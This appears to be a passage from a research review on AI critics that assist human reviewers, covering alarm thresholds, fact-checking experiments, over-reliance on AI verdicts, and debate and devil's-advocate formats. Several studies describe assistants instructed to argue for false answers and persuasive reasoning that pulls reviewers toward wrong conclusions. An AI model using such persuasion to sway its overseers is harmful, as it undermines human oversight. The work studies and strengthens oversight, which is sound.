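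*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and withholding a correct objection wastes 90, the critic should show an objection when it is more than 10 / (10 + 90) = 10% likely to be correct. The threshold is 50% for a naming problem that would waste 10 minutes if missed, and 1% for a security hole that would waste 990. With a single threshold for every kind of objection, reviewers would therefore see too many quibbles or miss too many potentially serious problems.

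*M* and *F* also depend on the reviewer. If the reviewer would find half of the 90-minute flaws without help, *M* falls to 45 minutes and the threshold rises to 18%. If each false alarm also does 20 minutes' worth of damage by making the reviewer slower to believe later objections, *F* rises to 30 minutes and, with *M* at 90, the threshold is 25%. Nobody has measured this damage for AI critics, so a developer has to guess one of the most important numbers in the formula.

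The formula also needs an accurate *p*. The code-review tool in *DeputyDev* (2025) has its models attach a confidence score to each comment, and drops comments below a cut-off that differs between models. This is easy to do, but if a model is equally confident about real and invented bugs, the cut-off will remove both at the same rate. The scores will also be too high if the developer adjusted them on a test set with far more flaws than normal work contains.

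Even with a perfect estimate of *p*, a threshold hides some real flaws. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes a system that at first rejected 80% of sound programs. Its developers reduced that rate to 50% by treating style problems as minor. When they also tolerated some serious security warnings, the rate fell to 20%, but the system then caught only 42% of flawed programs. Removing style complaints first is probably safer, because the reviewer loses little if one of them was correct.

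### Ranking, merging and capping

A test at the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows the drawbacks of several other remedies. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran AI critics on past code changes that had caused financial losses. Each critic scored its own comments on whether they were nitpicks, whether the problem they raised was real and how severe it was. The table gives the results for one of the better set-ups.

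| Comments shown | Known bugs caught | False alarms among comments |
|---|---|---|
| All comments from one critic | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| After removing apparent nitpicks and invented problems | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| The ten most severe of these | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| The five most severe | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| The three most severe | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Comments that recurred among three critics, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
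| The merged comments after another AI check | 20.0% | 75.4% |

Showing only the three comments ranked most severe, instead of the top ten, lost almost half of the bugs, and nine out of ten comments were still false alarms. Severity measures how bad a flaw would be if it existed, so an invented security hole can push a real but less severe bug off the list. Ranking by severity multiplied by the probability that the flaw is real would avoid some of this, if the critic can estimate that probability.

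Merging comments from three critics did better than taking one critic's top five. Each critic submitted its top five comments, and the system combined those that recurred and dropped those that only one critic had made. The merged list caught more bugs and had a slightly smaller share of false alarms. But merging took three times as many critic runs and lost any bug that only one critic noticed. It would also keep any false alarm that the critics shared, which is a risk because all three used the same model.

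*DeputyDev* merges comments more simply, by combining all comments on the same line into one summary. This saves reading time but can obscure that a line has two separate flaws. Line 12, for example, accepts both `/safedir_old` and symbolic links. If the summary is only "the path test is unsafe", a programmer may fix the folder name check and leave the symbolic link flaw in place.

The extra AI check removed the most false alarms, but it also discarded more than a third of the bugs in the merged list. Lu and colleagues attribute these mistakes partly to comments placed on slightly wrong lines and to limits on how much code the model could read. They used open models from 2024, so a current critic should lose fewer bugs at each stage. Their percentages also imply only 45 test cases. The test still shows why a developer should measure the bugs lost as well as the false alarms removed.

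With a fixed cap, reviewers know the most they will have to read, but the cap stays the same however many flaws there are. If the cap is five and a large change has eight bugs, even a perfect critic must leave out three. A poor critic can still raise five quibbles about a small change. Critics already do worst on large changes. Zhang and colleagues found that tools identified a much smaller share of the issues in changes of at least 1,000 lines than in those of up to 50 lines. A cap that grows with the size of the change would hide fewer bugs, but the reviewer of a very large change would again face a long list.

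## When does an AI critic's verdict pull reviewers towards a wrong answer?

A critic can also mislead a reviewer with a single sentence that tells them what to decide. A programmer can test the claim "Line 12 lets in `/safedir_old`", but "This function is safe" gives them only a conclusion, which may influence how they read the code, or whether they read it.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the most useful evidence on this difference. In their fact-checking experiments, they split one AI fact-checker's output into evidence, reasoning and verdict, and showed different parts to different people.

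### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. In their example, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini's answer attributes the color to phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater decides whether the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

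The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini trained for this task. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material on each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotes from the search results.
4. It explains what the quotes imply about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The fact-checker counts as a critic because a verdict of "inaccurate" is an objection to another AI's sentence. Unlike a code critic, which raises no objection when it finds no error, the fact-checker explicitly labels the sentence accurate. When it misses an error, it therefore declares a false sentence accurate. The study's figures combine these misses with false alarms.

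The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

Individuals working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker. But the fact-checker's accuracy dropped faster than theirs as its confidence fell. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues gave these sentences to people to reach the combined accuracy of 89.3% mentioned earlier.

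They then tested whether an AI that was worse than people at the difficult sentences could help people do even better on them.

### Ten versions of the same help

This second wave had ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked without the fact-checker. Another saw its search results, and a third saw those results and the selected quotes. Six groups saw some combination of reasoning, verdict and confidence, ranging from a bare verdict to the full output. The last group saw two outputs side by side, one with an argument that the sentence was accurate and the other with an argument that it was inaccurate.

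The researchers warned everyone who had help that it could be misleading, and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect. The table shows how often people rated the 280 sentences correctly. It splits the results for every group, including those that did not see the verdict, by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
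|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the paper's other figures. The earlier majority vote was also 71.3% accurate, by coincidence.

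Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They made people 8 points more accurate on sentences the AI got right and no less accurate on those it got wrong, where the small gain could easily be due to chance.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict made people about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the first effect raised overall accuracy by roughly 9 points and the second lowered it by 6.5. The net gain was too small to distinguish from no effect.

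Showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem. People who saw the quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 84% of the time where the AI was right, but still did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. They followed wrong verdicts even though the interface marked them as doubtful. On every sentence the AI got wrong, at least 38% of its runs had reached the opposite verdict, and the interface described even 65% confidence as "low".

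A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict caused statistically significant over-reliance. These two formats may still be unsafe, because the larger of their drops was almost as big as the drop for a verdict with confidence and narrowly missed significance.

The two opposing outputs neither helped people where the AI was right nor hurt them where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored the outputs, since this version had twice as much text as the next longest. They also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of two-sided arguments. Other researchers have studied such arguments more closely.

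### Would more effort or more reliable advice help?

People might follow a wrong verdict because they don't care enough to check it. To test this, the researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, so the bonus probably made them try harder. But it did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the reasoning and verdict. The quotes also helped less when raters were offered the bonus. Raters with both scored 72.4%, not significantly better than the 68.9% for unaided raters with the bonus.

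People with a verdict also took longer over each sentence than people without help, so they were not simply copying the answer to save time. Longer reading does not explain why the quotes helped, because the group that saw only search results took the longest and hardly improved.

The best format depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table were the same on other sentences, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict would help more than showing them quotes wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But at roughly that point, the AI alone becomes as accurate as a person with either kind of help. So if accuracy is the only goal, there is almost no range of AI accuracy in which a company should both ask a person and show them the verdict. This calculation is rough because people are more accurate on easier sentences. But it explains why a format that does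 well in a test on all outputs may be a poor choice once the AI handles the easy ones by itself.

To measure the benefit for the whole system, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotes condition with 264 people, which gave them enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was correct for 84.5% of the difficult sentences. When combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, with about 69 fewer mistakes than the AI made alone.

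That is 2 points better than the combination with unaided people, but the quotes may not account for all of the improvement. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, whereas this experiment was open to people who had taken part in the earlier ones, so some participants had practised. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on, which could make any combined figure slightly too high.

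### Why a verdict pulls harder than a quote

An example in the paper shows how information can get lost between the evidence and the verdict. The fact-checker must decide whether strawberries supply a significant share of the vitamin C a person needs. It quotes a health page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and a food database that lists 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries. Its verdict is "accurate", with 95% confidence.

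But it also quotes a research article reporting that fresh strawberries contain 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams. At 5 mg, 100 grams would supply an eighth of the daily need. The fact-checker leaves this range out of its reasoning about the amount. The verdict is probably still reasonable, but reading the quotes first gives reviewers a reason to hesitate that they may never notice if they read the verdict first.

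Quotes also contain fewer of the AI's mistakes, because only errors from the first three of the five steps can affect them, while errors from any step can affect the verdict. Suppose the fact-checker had found the right figures but misread 58.8 mg as 5.88 and called the claim inaccurate. A rater with only the quotes could compare 58.8 with 40 and get the right answer. A rater who also saw the reasoning and verdict would have to notice the slip and then trust their own comparison over the AI's.

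Jain and colleagues point out that their result is limited because they divided the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was sound. When the verdict was wrong, the quotes may often have been correct and useful. The experiment therefore shows that people can cope with good evidence from an AI that draws the wrong conclusion, but we can learn much less from it about how they cope with misleading evidence. If the search had returned a page with the wrong vitamin content, the quote could have misled people as badly as a wrong verdict. A critic that quotes only the passages that support its objection would create the same problem.

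Another possible reason is that explanations make people less likely to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could click to open two documents the AI had used. Of the people who received no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who received one. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less, although the relationship was fairly weak.

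In Warren and colleagues' study, participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change either figure, which seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where reasoning did harm. But every participant saw a verdict, so the study could not measure how far the verdict itself pulled people from the answer they would have given alone. Participants could also ask for more research without having to say the AI was wrong, which makes disagreement easier.

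The researchers originally planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In three trial sessions, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use its verdict. This is very little evidence, but it suggests that the wording of the task affects anchoring. Asking "Do you agree with the critic?" instead of "Is this function safe?" directs a reviewer's attention to the critic rather than the code.

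Evidence can help only if people read it. Warren and colleagues note that in an earlier study, where the sources were links to other websites, people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Their own participants could open the documents on the same page, and nearly all did so at least once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes *Evaluative AI*, an approach that presents evidence for and against every possible answer without recommending one.

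### Raters who had practised

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave, with about 471 people in each condition, after many of their raters had gained experience. Unaided raters got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, they improved from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%.

By then, the quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest format, with quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. In the second wave, people with this format had done no worse than unaided people. Practice seems to have improved the judgment of people working alone much more than that of people who saw the AI's conclusions.

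Combining the AI with practised, unaided people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% when they saw the quotes and 88.9% when they saw everything the critic produced. The AI alone scored 87.7%, so showing everything removed more than half of the improvement that unaided people had made. Showing everything takes a developer the least effort, but with these raters it gave the worst result of the three.

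Researchers who developed this line of work at Google DeepMind have left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first goal is to build better judges, which may be people, AI systems or combinations of the two.

### Do people stop trusting an AI that is always wrong?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn how far to trust a fact-checker, which is different from getting better at fact-checking.

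Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, true or not. They told participants that their "advisor" might not always be correct.

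In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. The table shows how many then adopted its answer.

| Experiment and final question | Did people learn the correct answer after each conversation? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
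|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: a question they had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: a question they had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answers, they relied less on the assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be chance, but nothing suggests that four consecutive wrong answers made people more careful.

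Feedback did not make people careful enough, either. In the first experiment, people had just learned that the assistant had been wrong four times out of four, and 61% still adopted its next answer. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many were following advice they did not consider reliable. A good record was also dangerous when the assistant then made a mistake. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded people 96% of the time, although this figure comes from only 24 people.

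People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they estimated that the misleading assistant had made more mistakes than the accurate one. In the third, they resisted its wrong answers more often than correct ones during the first four conversations. But they did not apply this doubt to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

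The students in the cry-wolf experiment did become wary of a bad alarm, but they found out after every trial whether it had been right. On this evidence, experience with a bad critic protects reviewers only if they find out when it was wrong.

People also seem to trust these systems from the start. The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with human participants who had received the same instructions. In the first conversation, the AI changed the minds of 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers changed the minds of 50%. Trust in the AI then fell if the AI made mistakes, but a perfect record did not clearly raise trust, partly because it had little room to rise.

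In the third experiment, arguing for an answer also made it more persuasive. Some participants received only one line stating the supposedly correct answer. This persuaded 17% of people on the last question, while a conversation persuaded 42%. In the early conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. With the one-line answers, the figures were 25% and 32%, so people could not tell true answers from false ones. Reasoning therefore helped people somewhat to recognise the truth, but it also made falsehoods more persuasive. Similarly, the DeepMind raters did best with a reasoned verdict when the verdict was right and worst with one when it was wrong.

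Working reviewers would probably be persuaded less often than these participants. The first three experiments used psychology students, nobody earned more for being accurate, and everyone had only five short conversations. Real critics are also rarely wrong every time, and their developers don't normally instruct them to defend false answers. Paying for accuracy might not have changed much, though, since the bonus in the DeepMind study didn't reduce over-reliance.

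### Four ratings from one critique

A critique might influence a rating even if it contains no verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which four researchers with relevant backgrounds each rated a research paper with the help of a ChatGPT critique. The critique listed the paper's strengths and weaknesses but gave no score, and the researchers could also read the original.

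They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original ICLR 2025 reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. Wang and colleagues think the detailed list of good and bad points may have anchored everyone near the borderline.

If so, the four were not simply adopting the AI's opinion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. A long list with many entries on both sides may just make any paper look borderline.

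Four people and one paper aren't enough to establish this, however. Wang and colleagues picked the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, and four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without an AI. No comparison group rated the paper without the critique. Two of the four reviewers never opened the paper, so they may have agreed because they had the same limited information, not because the critique anchored them. The two who did open it both gave it a 5, but two ratings are too few to separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the paper. A proper test would randomly give reviewers of many papers either the critique or no help, and compare how much their ratings vary.

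The possibility is still worth testing because a conference chair could easily mistake scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 for four independent opinions.

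## Does arguing the other side protect reviewers from a wrong AI answer?

If a verdict sways reviewers, an obvious remedy is to show them the case against it too. Showing two opposing outputs made no clear difference in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, but other researchers have tried shorter arguments, lists of likely answers and language models that play devil's advocate. Most of these formats make people less willing to stick with the challenged answer. This helps when the answer is wrong but does harm when it is right, so their value depends a good deal on how often the answer is wrong.

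### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments on 192 people from a website for paid studies. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model, an early version of GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

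The experiment went as follows:

1. The participant chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right, before any contact with the model.
2. Half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The others skipped this step.
3. Everyone questioned the model freely. The researchers had suggested tactics, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer.
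4. The participant gave a final answer and a new probability.

The study used difficult questions because of doubts about an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias*, the shorter version of their paper, which they presented at the AAAI conference. On general-knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who did not (4.5 on average, against 5.6). The researchers suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. The evidence is not conclusive, because harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. But the copying strategy would produce good scores without anyone catching the model in a mistake, and its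 advantage over the model alone would disappear once the model knew everything the person knew.

On the new questions, participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time, so anyone who had copied its answers would have beaten the average participant. Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time afterwards, compared with 69% for those who did not. Only the 69% figure is significantly below the model's accuracy, but the difference between the two groups was not significant, so these results do not show that the arguments helped.

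The arguments did make people less sure of the model's answer. On a log-odds scale, where equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts, participants moved 1.60 towards the model's answer without the arguments and 1.07 with them. Someone who began at 50% would end up about 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them.

Recchia and colleagues hoped the arguments would help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People could already do this to some extent, moving on average 1.51 towards right answers and 0.80 towards wrong ones. If the arguments had improved their judgment, this gap would have been wider in the group that read them, but the researchers found no sign that it was. As far as the experiment could show, the arguments reduced belief in the model's right and wrong answers alike.

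The accuracy figures look better for the arguments. Participants who read them were more accurate where the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss where it was right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated, and the 2026 version's summary of the experiment omits it. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if accuracy on the rest didn't change, a 4-point difference overall would mean a fairly large effect of about 16 points on that quarter.

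Accuracy can improve even if people lose confidence in the model's answers across the board, because a person was scored as correct if they gave the right answer more than a 50% chance. When the model was right, most people were probably well over 50% confident in its answer, so a little doubt didn't change their final answer. When it was wrong, more of them were probably close to 50%, and the same doubt could take them below it. If this explanation is right, the arguments helped only because people already had some sense of when the model was wrong.

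The extra doubt made people's probability estimates less accurate. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. The researchers explain that the group without arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The result could reverse with a less accurate model. Less accurate estimates matter for oversight if a company uses reviewers' stated confidence to decide what to escalate.

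Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations, out of a possible 192 (one per participant), in which people got the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model happened to support the right answer when the participant asked, so there was no error to catch. In 40, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. This is encouraging, but a newer model may be consistent when it is wrong, leaving fewer contradictions to find.

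### Two likely answers instead of one

A milder kind of opposition is to show the reviewer a second answer next to the first. For questions where GPT-5-mini had reported low confidence, Xu and colleagues had it give its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The table shows how often people were right on the 122 questions in the final test.

| | AI's own answer right (46 questions) | AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
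|---|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| **People who saw two answers** | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with this help caught up with it. About two-thirds of their 10-point gain came from questions the AI had right, and the improvement was significant only on those questions. When the AI's own answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time, compared with 77% when it was right. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were correct 22% of the time, because one of the two was sometimes right. Those who rejected both suggestions were correct 28.9% of the time.

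Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is mild, since people with this help did no worse on those questions than people without help. The researchers also did not test whether chance could explain the difference between the 17-point gain where the AI was right and the 5-point gain where it was wrong. Both estimates are imprecise, partly because only 46 people tried this kind of help.

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw similar lists were much less accurate than unaided people on questions the model got wrong. The gap was probably larger because unaided people did better on those questions, getting 36.7% right, compared with 19.3% here. A list of answers is therefore most dangerous when reviewers are good at the task and the list omits the correct answer.

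Xu and colleagues found examples of this too. On 15 questions, neither suggestion was correct and the people who saw them answered incorrectly as a group, although most unaided people had been right. Some of these questions asked people to interpret a joke, and others were long, tedious logic puzzles, where accepting a suggested answer saved work. But on 18 other questions, most people gave the right answer even though neither suggestion was correct, often because one of them was close and easy to fix.

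The order of the two suggestions may also matter. On some science and reasoning questions, the correct suggestion that people failed to pick was often the second one. Xu and colleagues think people anchored on the first. If so, a second answer will offer little protection unless the developer shuffles the order.

### A language model as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate attacks one answer instead of leaving the reviewer to compare a list of them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to GPT-3.5. They had 120 groups of two or three people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw the recommendation of an AI called RiskComp, and then discussed the case in an online chat. The group's decision was the majority of its members' final predictions.

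The researchers designed RiskComp to give poor advice by training it on data that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences. In the group tasks, its advice was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. These defendants made up a quarter of the cases, so its overall accuracy was only about 56%.

The researchers built four versions of the advocate. Two attacked RiskComp's recommendation, and two attacked the view most of the group held at the start. For each target, one version only posted three short criticisms, while the other joined the chat. The interactive version classified what the writer of each message was doing, and replied only if the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the position under attack. Some groups had no advocate.

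Only the interactive advocate that attacked RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, and only just (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance of at least one such result would be nearly one in five even if none of them worked. It is also unclear how this advocate helped, because no version significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The non-interactive attack on RiskComp may even have led groups to follow more of its correct recommendations, perhaps because weak criticism reassures people about its target, but this effect was not quite significant.

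The interactive advocate was least reliable on the defendants whom RiskComp's training data had left out, which is where groups needed it most. Chiang and colleagues had given the advocate RiskComp's recommendation but no information about how they had trained the model. In one group, an advocate asked, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was the right question, but nobody in the chat had the evidence to answer it. An AI critic that is given only an answer, and not the data or tests behind it, has the same limitation.

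The advocates that argued against the majority view did not significantly affect accuracy. This fits the older finding that assigned dissent between people is weaker than sincere dissent. GPT-3.5 also argued clumsily, sometimes repeating an argument until people ignored it. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Members of the groups with the most successful advocate rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. A company that chose its critic by asking reviewers how well they had done could easily reject the critic that helped them most.

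More recent work has mostly moved away from questions with a known answer. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students redesigned a website where residents report potholes and other local problems. For some students, an AI agent wrote deliberately adversarial objections from the point of view of residents or city staff. These students reconsidered their designs more than students who only reviewed their own work, and they produced and discarded more ideas than students who worked through written instructions for finding such objections. But the written instructions also increased reconsideration, so students got part of the benefit without an AI opponent. The study had no correct design to compare with, so it can't show whether the students reconsidered the right things.

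### Recommending, analysing or attacking

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, come closest to a direct test of whether opposition works better with a less accurate AI. In this small, early study, 140 people sorted 20 news items into business, entertainment or politics. They first chose a category themselves and then received help from software that was right either 90% or 65% of the time. The researchers told them which. In a pilot study, people were right about 80% of the time. The software helped in one of three ways:

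- As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- As an analyser, it highlighted the evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely, but did not choose.
- As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the participant's own choice, and suggested another category to consider. It did this even when it agreed with the participant.

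The software classified text and highlighted words, so unlike a language model it could not argue in sentences.

When the software was 90% accurate, people did best with the recommender. At 65% accuracy, they did best with the analyser, although its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance compared with the analyser at 90% accuracy and with the recommender at 65%. At both levels, it also led people to make more mistakes when the software was right.

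The devil's advocate did badly even when the software was often wrong. It argued against the participant's answer, not the software's. Participants were right about 80% of the time whichever software they had, so around four in five of its arguments were against a correct answer. Arguing against a reviewer's answer is a poor way to protect them from another AI's error, unless they have already adopted that error.

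### When opposition pays

A short calculation makes the tradeoff explicit. Call the answer under attack the first answer, whether it comes from the AI or from the reviewer, and suppose that there are only two options. Let *w* be the share of first answers that are wrong. Opposition leads people to correct an extra share *r* of the wrong ones and to abandon an extra share *s* of the right ones. Then

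change in accuracy = *wr* − (1 − *w*)*s*,

which is positive if *w* > *s* / (*r* + *s*).

If arguing the other side is equally likely to make reviewers abandon a right answer or a wrong one, it improves accuracy only when more than half of the first answers are wrong. If it is four times as likely to make them abandon a wrong answer as a right one, it helps when more than 20% of the first answers are wrong. With more than two options, these thresholds are higher because a reviewer who abandons a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

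The largest benefit so far comes from an experiment in which most first answers were wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then had them read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it.

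The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject, so they could observe changes of mind in both directions. This is a sensible way to study persuasion, but it means the 16-point gain may not carry over to reviewers who are usually right.

Suppose the debate led 10% of the people who started out right to accept the false statement. It must then have corrected about 35% of those who started out wrong to produce the observed gain. At the same rates, if 80% had started out right, the debate would have corrected 7 people in every 100 and misled 8, a net loss of one percentage point.

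Carro and colleagues also tested a single adviser, a model that argued for the true statement in half the cases and for the false one in the rest. It did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise reports that people and judge models assessed factual claims more accurately after a debate than with a single adviser. But an adviser that argues for a falsehood half the time is easy to outperform. The AI that a company reviews is usually right much more often, so it is much harder to improve on simply following its answers.

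The next table compares how often the AI's first answer was wrong with how arguing the other side changed reviewers' accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early fact-checking experiment included in the table, gave some people ChatGPT's explanation of whether a claim was true and gave others its arguments for both sides.

| Experiment | Answer under attack | How often it was wrong | Effect on overall accuracy |
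|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Person's own | About 20% | Worse than a recommendation from 90% accurate software, and worse than analysis from 65% accurate software |
| Si and colleagues | AI's | 22% | Better than no help was not the test; no significant gain over search results |
| Recchia and colleagues | AI's | 25% | 73% with arguments, 69% without; not significant |
| Chiang and colleagues | AI's | About 44% | Significant gain with one of two advocates |
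| Carro and colleagues | Person's own | 59% | Rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |

Clear gains appeared only where the first answer was wrong at least 40% of the time, which fits the pattern the formula predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and comparison groups. The DeepMind experiment doesn't fit particularly well, since its fact-checker was wrong on almost 40% of the difficult sentences and two-sided arguments still had no clear effect. A stronger test would keep the arguments the same and vary only how often the first answer is wrong.

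### Can people tell which side is right?

The other half of the formula is the ratio of *r* to *s*, which depends on whether people can recognise the better argument. Carro and colleagues' judge models show how much this can vary, even with almost the same share of wrong first answers. The debates apparently helped GPT-5.2, which was right 84.9% of the time before them and 90.4% after. They may have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not quite significant.

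An example from Si and colleagues shows why a false argument can be easy to spot. The claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Both parts are true, so ChatGPT had to generate a false argument against them. It cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft has visited, and Neptune's 14 known moons as proof that the planet doesn't have more than 13. Anyone who reads this argument carefully will trust the original claim more.

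Two-sided arguments significantly reduced over-reliance in that experiment. People who read a one-sided explanation that was wrong judged only 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 49% for people without help. But overall, people who read both sides were no more accurate than people who read search results (73%). People who read a one-sided explanation scored 74% overall, so adding the other side probably lost about as much accuracy when that explanation was right as it gained when it was wrong. ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023 than current models, which can presumably defend a falsehood without such obvious blunders. That could make *s* larger, unless models also become better at exposing falsehoods.

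Sometimes people doubt the AI too much. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI's advice contradicted someone's own answer, they were unlikely to change their mind even if the advice was correct. They were fairly good at rejecting wrong advice, but advice that was both wrong and contrary to their answer was uncommon, so the more common mistake was rejecting correct advice. Accuracy was higher when the person and the AI answered independently and a second person settled any disagreement, mostly because the second person tended to confirm the AI's correct answers. A devil's advocate who argued against the AI's advice would probably have led people to reject correct advice even more often.

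### Aiming opposition at doubtful answers

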